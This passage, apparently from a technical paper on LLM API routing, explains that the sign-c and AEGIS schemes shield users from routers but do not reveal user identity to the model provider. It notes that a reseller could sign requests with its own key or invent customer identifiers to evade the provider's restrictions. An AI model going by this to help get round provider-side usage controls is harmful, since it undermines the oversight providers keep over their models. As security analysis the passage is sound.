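sign-c and AEGIS protect the user from the router, but they do not tell the provider who the user is. With sign-c, a reseller could run the shim itself and sign its customers' requests with its own key. With AEGIS, the provider receives an ordinary request from the router's account. It can still read the prompt, so its pattern detection would continue to work. An honest router could add an identifier for each customer, but a reseller that wanted to evade the provider's restrictions could make the identifiers up.
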